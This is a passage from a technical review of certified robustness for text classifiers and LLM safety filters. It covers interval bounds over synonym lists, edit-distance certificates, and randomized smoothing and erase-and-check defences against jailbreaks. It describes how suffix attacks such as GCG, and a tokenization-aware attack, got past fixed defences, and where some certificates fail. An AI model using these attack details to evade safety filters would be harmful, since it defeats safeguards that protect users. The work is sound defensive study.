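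In the five-token model, "good" is at (2.0, 2.0). Suppose three words can replace it: "great" at (2.6, 1.2) and two new tokens, "fine" at (1.6, 1.4) and "nice" at (1.4, 2.6). A classifier whose margin for "positive" is m = 4.3 − e₁ − e₂ labels all four words positive and "bad", at (2.3, 2.4), negative.

| Region | Shape | Area | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words themselves | four points | 0 | 0.3 |
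| Convex hull | a quadrilateral with a word at each corner | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| Box | 1.4 to 2.6 by 1.2 to 2.6 | 1.68 | −0.9 |

The hull also contains vectors that belong to no word, such as (1.8, 1.7), halfway between "good" and "fine". They don't affect the result here because a linear function always reaches its lowest value over a hull at one of the corners. A nonlinear network's margin can be lowest between words. For example, the margin |e₂ − 1.7| − 0.2 is positive for all four words but −0.2 at (1.8, 1.7), so a proof over the hull would fail even though every real text is safe.

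The box adds vectors that mix components from different words. Its corner (2.6, 2.6) takes the first component from "great" and the second from "nice". It also takes in "bad", which the hull leaves out. A competent classifier has to change its answer there, so no certificate over this box is possible, however tight the later bounds are. (The box round "good" and "great" alone excluded "bad". Adding "nice" stretched it upwards.)

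Verifiers mostly use boxes, because boxes are quick to build and interval propagation works on them. A text of n words gets n boxes, and one calculation covers every combination of the listed words.

### Word lists for film reviews

Two groups introduced this method in 2019. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) takes its lists from an earlier attack. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. A language model then filters out any candidate that makes the surrounding text much less likely. The lists depend only on the original text, so an attacker cannot drift away from its meaning by replacing a replacement. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the median review has 10³¹ possible versions and the maximum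 is 10²⁷¹.

A simpler defence would be to give neighbouring words the same embedding, so that no substitution could have any effect. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then force 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary to share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They trained three small models instead. One averages the word vectors, one is a convolutional network, and one is an LSTM, which reads the words in order and carries a memory along. The certified version of the training minimises

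*(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss over the boxes,*

where the loss measures the model's error and κ, 0.8 for these models, sets how much the worst case counts. The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training. For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same models in the ordinary way and with augmentation, which adds four randomly reworded copies of each review. The table gives two figures for each model on 1,000 test reviews: the certified accuracy and the accuracy against an attack that searches the lists. The true worst-case accuracy lies between them.

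| Training | Averaged words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8–9.6% | 0.1–7.9% | 0.0–6.9% |
| Augmented | 3.5–34.6% | 0.3–35.2% | 0.0–33.0% |
| Certified | 68.9–70.5% | 74.2–75.0% | 63.0–64.7% |

For the certified convolutional network, the proven lower bound on accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy under attack. For the augmented one, the proven bound is close to zero and accuracy under attack is 35.2%, so its true robustness could be anywhere between the two. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. However, training the network to be certifiable lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

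Much of the success came from passing each pretrained word vector through a learned layer before the verifier draws the box. Training can then pull the vectors for the words on a list together and line them up with the axes. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy, compared with about 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

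Some of the certified accuracy may come from words that have no allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues noticed that a model could raise its certified accuracy by relying on such words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, so they deleted those words from the reviews. But 24,389 of the words they kept have no substitutes either. A model can still benefit from relying on them, and Jia and colleagues do not report how much their models did so.

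The lists also contain some poor substitutes. In reviews altered by the attack, "badly written" became "desperately written", "bad" became "wicked", and "ca n't wait till" became "could n't wait unless". Most of these swaps garble a review without reversing its verdict, so the same-answer assumption probably holds for sentiment. The assumption is riskier for tasks that depend on exact wording.

### A limit on the number of changes

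Jia's region lets every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, wanted to allow only a few changes, at most δ, anywhere in the text. A separate box for each position cannot express this limit, because any position might change and so needs a full-sized box, and together the boxes allow all the changes at once.

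Their solution is a simplex, a convex hull with one corner for each possible single change. Let x₀ be the original sequence of vectors and p₁ to p_M the sequences that differ from it by one substitution. The region is the convex hull of x₀ and the points

*x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀), for m from 1 to M.*

With δ = 2, the corner for replacing "good" with "great" puts the vector (3.2, 0.4) in that position, twice as far from "good" as "great" is. There may be no word at that point. The point halfway between this corner and the corner for a change at another position contains both substitutions at their actual size. More generally, a text with δ changes is the average of δ corners. The region therefore contains every text with up to δ changes but excludes most combinations in which every position changes fully.

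The verifier runs the first layer on each corner and records the smallest and largest value of each output. From the second layer on, it uses ordinary intervals.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on sentences from film reviews (SST) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). The word lists came from a database of paraphrases, filtered by part of speech. To imitate typing errors, each character had one alternative, taken from a neighbouring key. These regions are small enough to check completely. With three changes, an SST sentence has at most 5,136 versions at word level and 1,436,026 at character level. An AG News article has at most 260,282 versions with two character changes.

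The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered text, against an attack called HotFlip, and on the exhaustive check, which counts a text as correct only if the network classifies every version of it correctly.

| Texts and changes | Test | Ordinary training | Augmented | Trained on attacked texts | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 characters | unaltered | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
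| | HotFlip | 36.5% | 37.8% | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| | exhaustive check | 10.3% | 13.7% | 25.8% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 words | unaltered | 84.8% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| | HotFlip | 71.3% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 77.2% |
| | exhaustive check | 69.8% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 characters | unaltered | 89.5% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| | HotFlip | 75.4% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| | exhaustive check | 65.1% | 72.0% | 81.6% | 87.1% |

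On SST characters, training on attacked texts scored slightly better than certified training against the HotFlip attack. Under the exhaustive check, training on attacked texts scored 25.8% and certified training scored 73.1%. HotFlip had missed errors as simple as "sern" for "seen", which changed the label of "you've seen them a million times".

At word level the difference was only about two percentage points, and running all 5,136 versions takes so little compute that a certificate is unnecessary. Interval bounds become worthwhile with longer lists or more changes, because they take two passes through the network whatever the value of δ. They were tight only for networks trained for that purpose. Huang and colleagues call the bounds very loose for other networks, and suggest that this is because the vectors of the listed words lie too far apart. Using word vectors that place synonyms closer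 together raised the number of verified examples by up to 33.2%.

### Why the results stayed with small models

Both studies relied on small models trained to optimize the certified bound, inputs made of whole words or single characters, and substitution lists fixed in advance. A pretrained language model that uses subword tokens does not meet the training or input conditions.

Certification depends most on how the network was trained. Jia's convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way, had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, and a pretrained transformer has many more layers in which the intervals can widen. Attention alone does not rule out the method, since Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for it and certified 72.4% of test cases for a small attention model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. But they had trained that model for the bound too. Each pass over the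 data took two to four times as long as usual, and the certified networks fitted even their own training data poorly. Making them deeper or wider did not help. Training a large language model this way would mean discarding or heavily altering its pretrained weights, with an unknown loss of ability.

Subword tokens break the alignment between boxes and positions. Suppose "kind" is one token and its substitute "considerate" is two. The substitution shifts every later token by one position, so a box at a later position has to contain the candidates of two different words. A verifier could treat each pattern of lengths separately, but 20 words that each have one-token and two-token candidates produce 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. Restricting the lists to candidates with the same number of tokens avoids the problem but removes many natural synonyms.

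The same lists can be used with any model because they aren't derived from the model. But real users can make changes that the lists don't include.

### Moving synonyms together

A developer can shrink the box before training the rest of the network. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this by adjusting the word vectors. For each word, their training reduces the largest gap between the word and its synonyms in every component of the vectors. It also pushes randomly chosen other words away until they reach a set distance. Without this push, all the words would collapse together, as in the single group that contained both "good" and "bad".

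| Data | Certified training alone | With adjusted word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 76.73% | 84.78% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 88.72% | 93.66% |
| SST-2 (the two-class version of SST) | 69.15% | 76.95% |

These are certified accuracies for a small convolutional network. The adjusted vectors reached 72.37% on IMDB even when the rest of the network had one round of ordinary training, so much of the guarantee came from the size of the boxes. (Wang and colleagues give 67.83% for Jia's original convolutional network, below the 74.2% that Jia reported, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.)

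Wang and colleagues also trained on a random part of each synonym list and then certified against the full list. As that part shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly with the earlier method and more slowly with adjusted vectors, so the adjustment helps with synonyms not used in training. The certificate still covers only the words in the full list, which the verifier has to know.

Wang and colleagues say that the method does not generalise to BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because interval bounds on attention are too loose. They compare their small network with two methods that certify BERT by voting over altered copies of the input. These two methods reached 69.20% and 75.25% on IMDB, and the small network had a stronger guarantee than either.

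### Any edit at all

Replacements keep the length of a text fixed. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni worked on changes that a user can program, a broader family than synonym lists. Their 2021 method handles a small number of changes to the input of an LSTM, according to Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, who went further and dropped the list. Their certificate covers every text within a given edit distance, counted in characters. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.)

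Boxes are no use for this region. If any character can appear at any position, the box at each position has to contain the whole alphabet, so the enclosure contains every text of that length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much the margin can change per edit. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, the radius is 2, because two edits leave a margin of at least 0.3.

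They obtain G by multiplying three factors:

- the most that one edit can move the sequence of character vectors, which is the length of the longest vector (for an insertion or deletion) or the largest distance between two vectors (for a replacement), whichever is greater
- the most that the convolution can enlarge a change, found by adding the sizes of its weight matrices, since each character passes under every part of the filter
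- the size of the difference between the final weights for the two classes.

A network with more convolutional layers has one such factor for each layer. The method compares sequences of different lengths between layers by aligning their vectors and adding the norm of each unmatched vector to the distance. The network sums its vectors over all positions before the final step, so shifting the rest of the text does not add to the effect of an insertion.

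For networks trained in the ordinary way on SST-2, G ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured vector length, and they could certify nothing. They therefore divided each layer's output by its own constant during training, which kept G at 1 or below. This cut accuracy on SST-2 from 86–89% to 63–67%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

The networks have a single convolutional layer and read lower-case characters one at a time. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

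| Data | Unaltered | 1 edit, exhaustive check | 1 edit, certified | 2 edits, survived attack | 2 edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The Fake-News results are the best by far, but they come from only 50 articles. On the other datasets, the method certifies between 41% (SST-2) and 63% (AG News) of the texts that the network classifies correctly under any single edit. Checking every edited version gives the exact answer but takes between two seconds and about two minutes per text, while the certificate takes about a hundredth of a second or less. The researchers ran out of time for the exhaustive check at two edits, so the certificate was the only method they had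 that proved anything in that case.

On AG News, the results are much lower when any edit is allowed. For 87.1% of articles, Huang's network was correct on every version with two typing errors from neighbouring keys, while the certified figure here for two arbitrary edits is 13.93%. The networks and training differ, but the regions also differ in size. One change gives at most 722 versions of an article under Huang's rules and up to 85,686 when any edit is allowed.

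Abad Rocamora and colleagues give several reasons why the method does not cover transformers. A tokenizer can turn one character edit into several token edits, so the tokenizer would need its own Lipschitz constant. Without a tokenizer, transformers do badly on some tasks that present text character by character. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. A review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), includes the method in its section on language models, but as a way to train convolutional classifiers.

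### An exact answer for one attention head

For a single attention head, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard over the boxes that verifiers use to enclose listed substitutions. It is easier over the explicit lists themselves, because the test that Ataei uses for a fixed query also gives the exact answer for them.

Suppose the token at the reading position is fixed, with attention weight 1 before normalisation and value 0. A second position can hold a token with weight 1 and value 0 or one with weight 3 and value 2. A third can hold a token with weight 1 and value 1 or one with weight 4 and value 1.2. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, and we want to find its highest possible output.

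To test whether the output can reach 1.4, we compute weight × (value − 1.4) for every candidate, take the largest result at each position and add these up. The fixed token gives −1.4. The second position gives 1.8, from the token with value 2. The third gives −0.4, from the token with value 1, because the token with value 1.2 has more weight and would pull the average down further. The sum is exactly 0, so 1.4 is the maximum. The test considers each position separately, so it doesn't have to go through the combinations.

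If the token at the reading position also has a list, the verifier repeats the search for each candidate on that list. For 20 tokens with nine choices each, it computes about 1,550 scores and values, then runs nine short searches for the highest reachable output, to cover all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ texts the lists produce. A box, by contrast, has far too many corners to enumerate, and the hardness proof depends on them.

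The method works because each position's vector can be chosen independently, but this is no longer true after one layer. In a model like GPT-2, the vector at position j then depends on the words chosen at all positions up to j. With nine choices per position, it can take up to 9ʲ values, or 59,049 at the fifth position. Choosing from these lists independently would also allow impossible combinations, such as one position's vector computed with "good" in the text and the next one's with "great" in its place. Enclosing the lists in boxes keeps them manageable but brings back the hard problem.

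Even the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small may each have a different worst-case text. Adding up their worst cases gives a valid bound on their combined output, but there may be no text that comes near that bound.

### Real texts, but only listed ones

A region built from word lists contains texts that a user can type, often an enormous number of them, unlike a small embedding ball. The enclosure also contains meaningless vectors, which can make a proof fail, but a sound certificate is still correct about the listed texts.

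The certificate does not cover a synonym that the list omits, a misspelling, a rearranged sentence or an added phrase. Adding candidates reduces these gaps but also enlarges the boxes, and each new candidate may be a word that changes the right answer. In the toy example, adding "nice" to the list enlarged the box enough to include "bad".

A certificate can also cover 10³¹ versions of a text even if only a small share of its words can change. Thirty-three words with eight alternatives each produce that many versions, and a review can contain hundreds of words. Anyone publishing such a certificate should therefore release the substitution lists, state what share of the words in a typical text has any substitute, and have people read a sample of the altered texts to check that the answer should stay the same.

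## Certifying by random changes and voting

Bound propagation has to follow numbers through every layer, so its results for language models cover small networks, single attention heads or models trained for the purpose. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the model. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results. Two similar inputs produce many of the same altered copies, so their averages can't differ by much, however erratic the model is on any single copy. The argument applies equally to a small classifier and to GPT-4o, which outsiders can only query over the internet.

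The model gives each input z a score f(z) between 0 and 1. For a safety filter, a score of 1 means harmful. The smoothed score g(x) is the average of f(z) over randomly changed copies z of x, and the smoothed filter flags x if g(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version for images in 2019. Their method adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose an image has a smoothed score of p and an attacker moves it by a Euclidean distance δ. The new score is then at least

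*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),*

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write the certified radius for a general threshold as

*R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).*

For a majority vote, τ is 0.5 and the second term is zero. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move equally, each can change by about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale. With p = 0.6, the radius is only 0.13. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

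Adding Gaussian noise to a language model's embeddings would certify a ball in embedding space, which may contain only one text. Certifying a region of token sequences requires randomly changing the tokens themselves.

### Hiding tokens

The simplest such change replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability b, independently of the others. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of x to get x′, and we mask the same random positions in both texts. With probability bᵈ, the mask hides all d changed positions. The two masked copies are then identical, so the model gives them the same score. Otherwise at least one changed token is visible, and in the worst case the score drops from 1 to 0. This happens with probability 1 − bᵈ, so

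*g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − bᵈ).*

The attacker can choose any positions and any replacement tokens, so the bound covers a Hamming ball. With b = 0.9, a perfect score of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound certifies six changes, because 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and 0.9⁷ = 0.48. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257, that ball contains about 6 × 10³² texts. The drawback is that the filter must classify each copy with 90% of the prompt hidden.

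| Share of tokens hidden | Changes certified with a perfect score and τ = 0.5 | Average number of visible tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 15 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 1 |

A perfect score is not realistic at the noise levels in the lower rows. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of words that must change before a request stops being harmful. For "how to make a bomb", K is 1, because replacing "bomb" with "cake" is enough. If a mask hides all K of these words, a sensible filter has no reason to flag what remains, so the smoothed score can be at most 1 − bᴷ. Substituting this into the bound gives the condition

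*bᵈ > τ + bᴷ.*

It follows that d must be less than K, as it should be, since K changes can make the request harmless. A majority vote makes this condition hard to meet. With b = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, certifying one change requires K to be at least 9, and certifying six requires at least 33. Most short requests don't contain that many telling words. To certify them, the developer has to lower the threshold, the noise or both.

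### Estimating the average

A 20-token prompt has about a million possible masks, and each extra token doubles that number. Certifiers therefore estimate g(x) from a random sample of n copies. They compute a lower confidence limit for the true average, usually by the Clopper-Pearson method, and use this limit in place of g(x). If the filter flags all n copies, the limit at 99% confidence is 0.01^(1/n). For 100 copies this is 0.955, so with b = 0.9 and τ = 0.5 the certificate covers five changes instead of six. With 1,000 copies the limit rises to 0.995, and the certificate covers six changes again.

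The 99% confidence level means that each prompt has at most a 1% chance of getting too large a radius because of an unrepresentative sample, so a test set of 1,000 prompts could contain about ten such errors. The confidence level doesn't describe how often attacks succeed. Within a correctly certified region, no attack can push the average below the threshold.

Every quantity estimated by sampling needs an allowance for sampling error. Zeng and colleagues proposed a tighter masking bound that depends on a second estimated quantity. According to Chen and colleagues, the calculation of that bound left out the second estimate's sampling error, and including it removes the improvement.

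The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system. If an operator certifies the vote but runs the original filter once on each unaltered prompt, the certificate does not cover that filter's answers. A live vote with few copies can also give the wrong answer by chance. In the example with six changes, the average after an attack could be as low as 0.53. A vote of 11 copies would then flag the prompt only about 58% of the time, even though the exact average is above the threshold.

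### The worst filter that fits the score

Masking is one of many possible random changes. Chen and colleagues derive a bound for any of them by treating the problem as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. Each possible altered copy z is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting z from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of getting z from the attacked prompt. They find the filter that would do worst on the attacked prompt while still having the measured score p on the original one, by choosing copies to flag whose weights add up to p and whose total value is as small as possible.

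Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, "good", "bad", "great", "the" and "film", and an attacker changes "good" to "bad". The random change replaces each token in the input with probability 0.4, and each of the other four tokens is equally likely to be the replacement.

| Token at the changed position | Share of copies of the original | Share of copies of the attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.1 |
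| great, the or film | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose the smoothed score on the original is 0.95. The worst filter flags the copies that are common for the original and rare for the attacked text. It flags everything in the first two rows, which adds 0.1 and 0.3 to the attacked score. To bring the original's score up to 0.95, it also flags half of the last row, which adds another 0.3 to the attacked score. The attacked score is therefore at least 0.7.

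Masking 40% of the tokens instead gives a bound of 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, because each copy is either equally likely under both texts or impossible under one of them. Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement never gives a worse bound than masking at the same score and noise level, but its advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With 50,257 tokens, a random replacement almost never produces the attacker's token, so the bound in this example is also about 0.35.

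The knapsack bound is the best possible given only the score p, because some possible filter reaches it. If the filter gives only yes-or-no answers, a second version of the calculation can improve the bound slightly. Any further improvement requires information about the actual model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

### Harm filters built on chat models

Chen and colleagues applied these bounds to filters made by prompting a chat model to label a request "safe" or "unsafe" and to choose "safe" when in doubt. Before the filter judges an altered copy, a separate language model tries to restore the changed words. The test requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the noise altered each token or character with probability 0.1. The table gives the average number of replacements certified per request.

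| Random change | Vicuna-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o | Limit set by the meaning of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The last column gives the average of K − 1. GPT-4o's certified radius of 2.02 tokens is close to that average, so a much larger radius would require the filter to flag requests that are no longer harmful.

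These results depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter flags a request if its score exceeds 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about five altered copies in 100,000. This figure comes from tests on harmless requests. If none of a request's 100,000 altered copies triggers the filter, its true score is below the threshold at 99% confidence. With 10% noise and a threshold of 0.5, the masking bound could not certify even one replacement, because the guaranteed score after one change is at most 0.1.

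Because the threshold is low, the live filter may need many runs to catch an attack. Chen and colleagues write that users need only a constant number of runs after certification, but an attacked request may score barely above the threshold. A filter that examined one altered copy of such a request would flag it about once in 22,000 tries. With 100,000 copies, the filter would flag at least one 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the number of samples limits practical use.

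The threshold also caps the certified radius on longer prompts. Chen and colleagues repeated each AdvBench request five times, which raised the limit set by meaning to 14.6 replacements. The Llama3-8B filter's certificates averaged 3.88 replacements with 10% of tokens masked and 6.84 with 25% masked. At this threshold, the masking bound cannot certify more than four replacements at 10% masking or seven at 25%, so even a perfect filter would have certified little more.

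For suffix attacks, the noise alters only the positions after the original request. With 25% noise, the average certified suffix is 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 6.57 for masking. The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 to GPT-4o, but the results table gives it for Llama-3-8B. An appendix also reports a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for this noise level. At that threshold, the masking bound would stop at five tokens, so the 6.57 average must come from the lower threshold.

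More noise lengthens the certified suffix, which averages 12.35 tokens with 50% masking. With 100% masking, the suffix has no effect on the filter, so the certified length is infinite. But a suffix such as "do not answer this" can withdraw a request, so Chen and colleagues warn against choosing the noise level only to maximize certified length.

### Strong attacks on fixed and random defences

Chen and colleagues also attacked chatbots with non-random defences, which included rejecting improbable text, adding safety reminders and adding an optimised safety prompt. Earlier attacks had often failed because they searched for a harmful token sequence, but the tokenizer could split the resulting text differently when the chatbot received it. The new attack ensures that the chatbot receives the same tokens the search found. With 20-token suffixes, it broke the defences on every request for Vicuna-7B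 and Llama3-8B. On Llama2-7B, the attack failed on 2% of requests against the optimised prompt and on none against the other defences.

The same attack failed against randomised defences on 62% to 88% of requests. This doesn't establish that these defences are much safer, because the random changes disrupt the attacker's search as well as the attack itself. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed phrase such as "do not answer this question" can defeat a masking filter that scored 82% against the search. The certificate is useful here because its lower limit doesn't depend on how well anyone searches.

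The fixed defences can still be useful despite a result of 0% against an attacker with full access to the model. Most of them stopped most of the attacks when the attacker did not know which defence was in place, and Chen and colleagues consider them more practical than smoothing.

### Deletions, insertions and synonyms

A mask keeps every token in its position, so the masking bound doesn't cover an attacker who inserts or removes words. Deleting tokens at random instead of masking them covers these edits too. If the attacker inserts a token, random deletion removes it with probability b, leaving an ordinary altered copy of the original. If the attacker replaces a token, we can delete the old and new tokens together, and if the attacker removes one, we can delete it from the original. For d edits of any kind, the copies therefore match with probability at least bᵈ, and the score falls by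 at most 1 − bᵈ, as before. CERT-ED, from 2024, uses random deletion to certify text classifiers within an edit distance.

Other methods choose the random changes to suit a narrower set of attacks. Ye and colleagues (2020) replace words with random entries from their synonym lists, which disturbs the meaning less than masking. Text-CRS, from 2023, uses separate types of noise for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. CluCERT, from 2025, certifies large language models against synonym substitution. Before taking the vote, it groups the altered copies by meaning and discards those whose meaning has changed too much. A proof for such a method has to account for the discarded copies, because the bounds above assume that every copy is included in the vote.

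### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues (2023) delete tokens systematically. To cover suffixes of up to d tokens, their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure. If the filter flags any version, the method flags the prompt.

Suppose the filter flags "how to make a bomb" and an attacker adds six tokens. The version with those six tokens erased is the original request, so the filter flags it and the attack fails. The filter's behaviour on the other versions doesn't matter. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the filter catches without one. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, this certificate has no sampling error.

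For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the method needs to run the filter 21 times. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the method has to try erasing every combination of tokens, up to the maximum number inserted. A 26-token prompt with up to six insertions has 313,912 versions to check, compared with seven for a suffix of up to six tokens.

The extra runs also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is harmless, but erasing the end leaves "How do I build a bomb". If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 runs produce a false alarm on 19% of harmless prompts.

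Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, measured how well defended chatbots follow harmless instructions. Erase-and-check lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3% on Vicuna and from 63.2% to 47.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo. They also found that, with this defence, suffixes from the GCG attack succeeded on 10.3% of requests to Qwen2.5. The guarantee does not rule out such failures when the filter misses the plain request or the suffix is longer than the number of tokens erased.

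### Guarantees that assume the attack will break

SmoothLLM applies voting to a chatbot's answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents it as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it should refuse. The method makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the majority determines whether the system refuses. The defence targets attacks such as GCG, whose strings of odd characters often stop working after small changes.

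Its guarantee assumes that an attack fails once at least k characters of the attack string have changed. Given k, one can calculate how often a random copy has enough changes, and from that how often most copies do. Suppose the string has 100 characters, the method has a 10% chance of changing each one, and 11 copies vote.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Chance that one copy breaks it | Chance that most copies break it |
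|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.6% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 63% |
| 15 | 7.3% | 0.005% |

The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on k, a property of the attack string. The defender can measure k for known attacks, but a new attacker can look for a string that still works after more changes. Chen and colleagues object that the assumption already implies the robustness it is supposed to prove. Their own certificates for random character changes, which average 3.84 characters for the GPT-4o filter, don't need this assumption.

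The defence by Lin and colleagues adds a step to this scheme, correcting or paraphrasing each disrupted copy so that the chatbot receives normal language. This greatly reduces the damage to ordinary use. Vicuna's accuracy on harmless instructions was 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with the best version of their method and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

Lin and colleagues also prove a theorem about the vote. Let α be the probability that the chatbot refuses one altered copy of the attacked prompt, and let N be the number of copies. The vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

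*α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).*

With ten copies and ε = 5%, α has to be at least 0.89. With two copies, a setting the paper recommends for speed, the formula would require an α above 1, so it can't guarantee 95%. The theorem shows that voting amplifies a defence that already works on most individual copies, but it doesn't identify any region of prompts on which α must be high.

To connect α with the amount of disruption q, they assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq for some positive constant L. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change, whereas this formula requires refusals to increase by at least Lq. The formula therefore also assumes that disruption breaks the attack. This doesn't hold for every attack, since 20% of PAIR's rewritten requests still succeeded against the best version on Vicuna.

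### A jailbreak certificate with a faulty condition

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make no assumption about the attack. Their method shows the model all of the system's own instructions but only k of the user's n tokens, chosen at random. It hides the other tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, so the visible ones keep their original positions. The researchers also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from such fragments.

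If an attacker changes r tokens, the selection avoids all of them with probability

*ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).*

This plays the same role as bᵈ in the masking bound. If p is the share of copies that vote for the winning class and q is the share that vote for the other, then in the worst case the attacker lowers p by 1 − ρ and raises q by the same amount. The vote is therefore safe if p − q > 2(1 − ρ), which is the last condition in the proof. But the theorem and the algorithm that computes the radius use the weaker condition p − q > 1 − 2ρ, whose threshold is lower by 1.

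A small example shows that the weaker condition is wrong. Suppose a prompt has ten user tokens, each copy shows seven of them, and the attacker changes one. The changed token is hidden in 30% of copies, so ρ = 0.3. Suppose also that the model complies when the attacker's token is visible and refuses otherwise. On the original prompt, it refuses every copy, so p − q = 1. This exceeds 1 − 2ρ = 0.4, so the algorithm certifies the change. But after the attack, the model complies on 70% of copies and the vote flips.

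Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens and report average certified radii of 14.3 to 15.2 tokens at that setting. The correct condition certifies no changes there, because a single change would require a margin above 1.4 and no margin can exceed 1. Even the faulty condition could certify at most seven changes with the 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence they describe.

Using the condition from the proof repairs the method but makes the certificates much smaller. The method could certify at most one change when 30% of the tokens are shown and about six when 10% are shown, in line with the masking bound. The attack tests do not depend on the theorem. At the 70% setting, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence of practical resistance but doesn't certify a region.

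### Counting how far a token moves

Certificates that count changed tokens treat every replacement alike. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) also accounts for the distance between the new token's embedding and the old token's. Its method selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. To cover added suffixes, the method first pads the prompt with dummy tokens, which the suffix replaces, so the length stays fixed.

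A simple calculation for one changed token shows what the extra information can gain. Suppose the method hides each token with probability b and adds Gaussian noise to the visible embeddings. If the changed token is hidden, the attack has no effect. If it is visible and its embedding has moved by δ, the noisy versions of the old and new embeddings still overlap. The smoothed score can fall by at most

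*(1 − b) × (2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1).*

The first factor alone is the masking bound for one change. The table uses the distances from "good" in the five-token model, with b = 0.5 and σ = 0.5.

| Replacement for "good" | Distance | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
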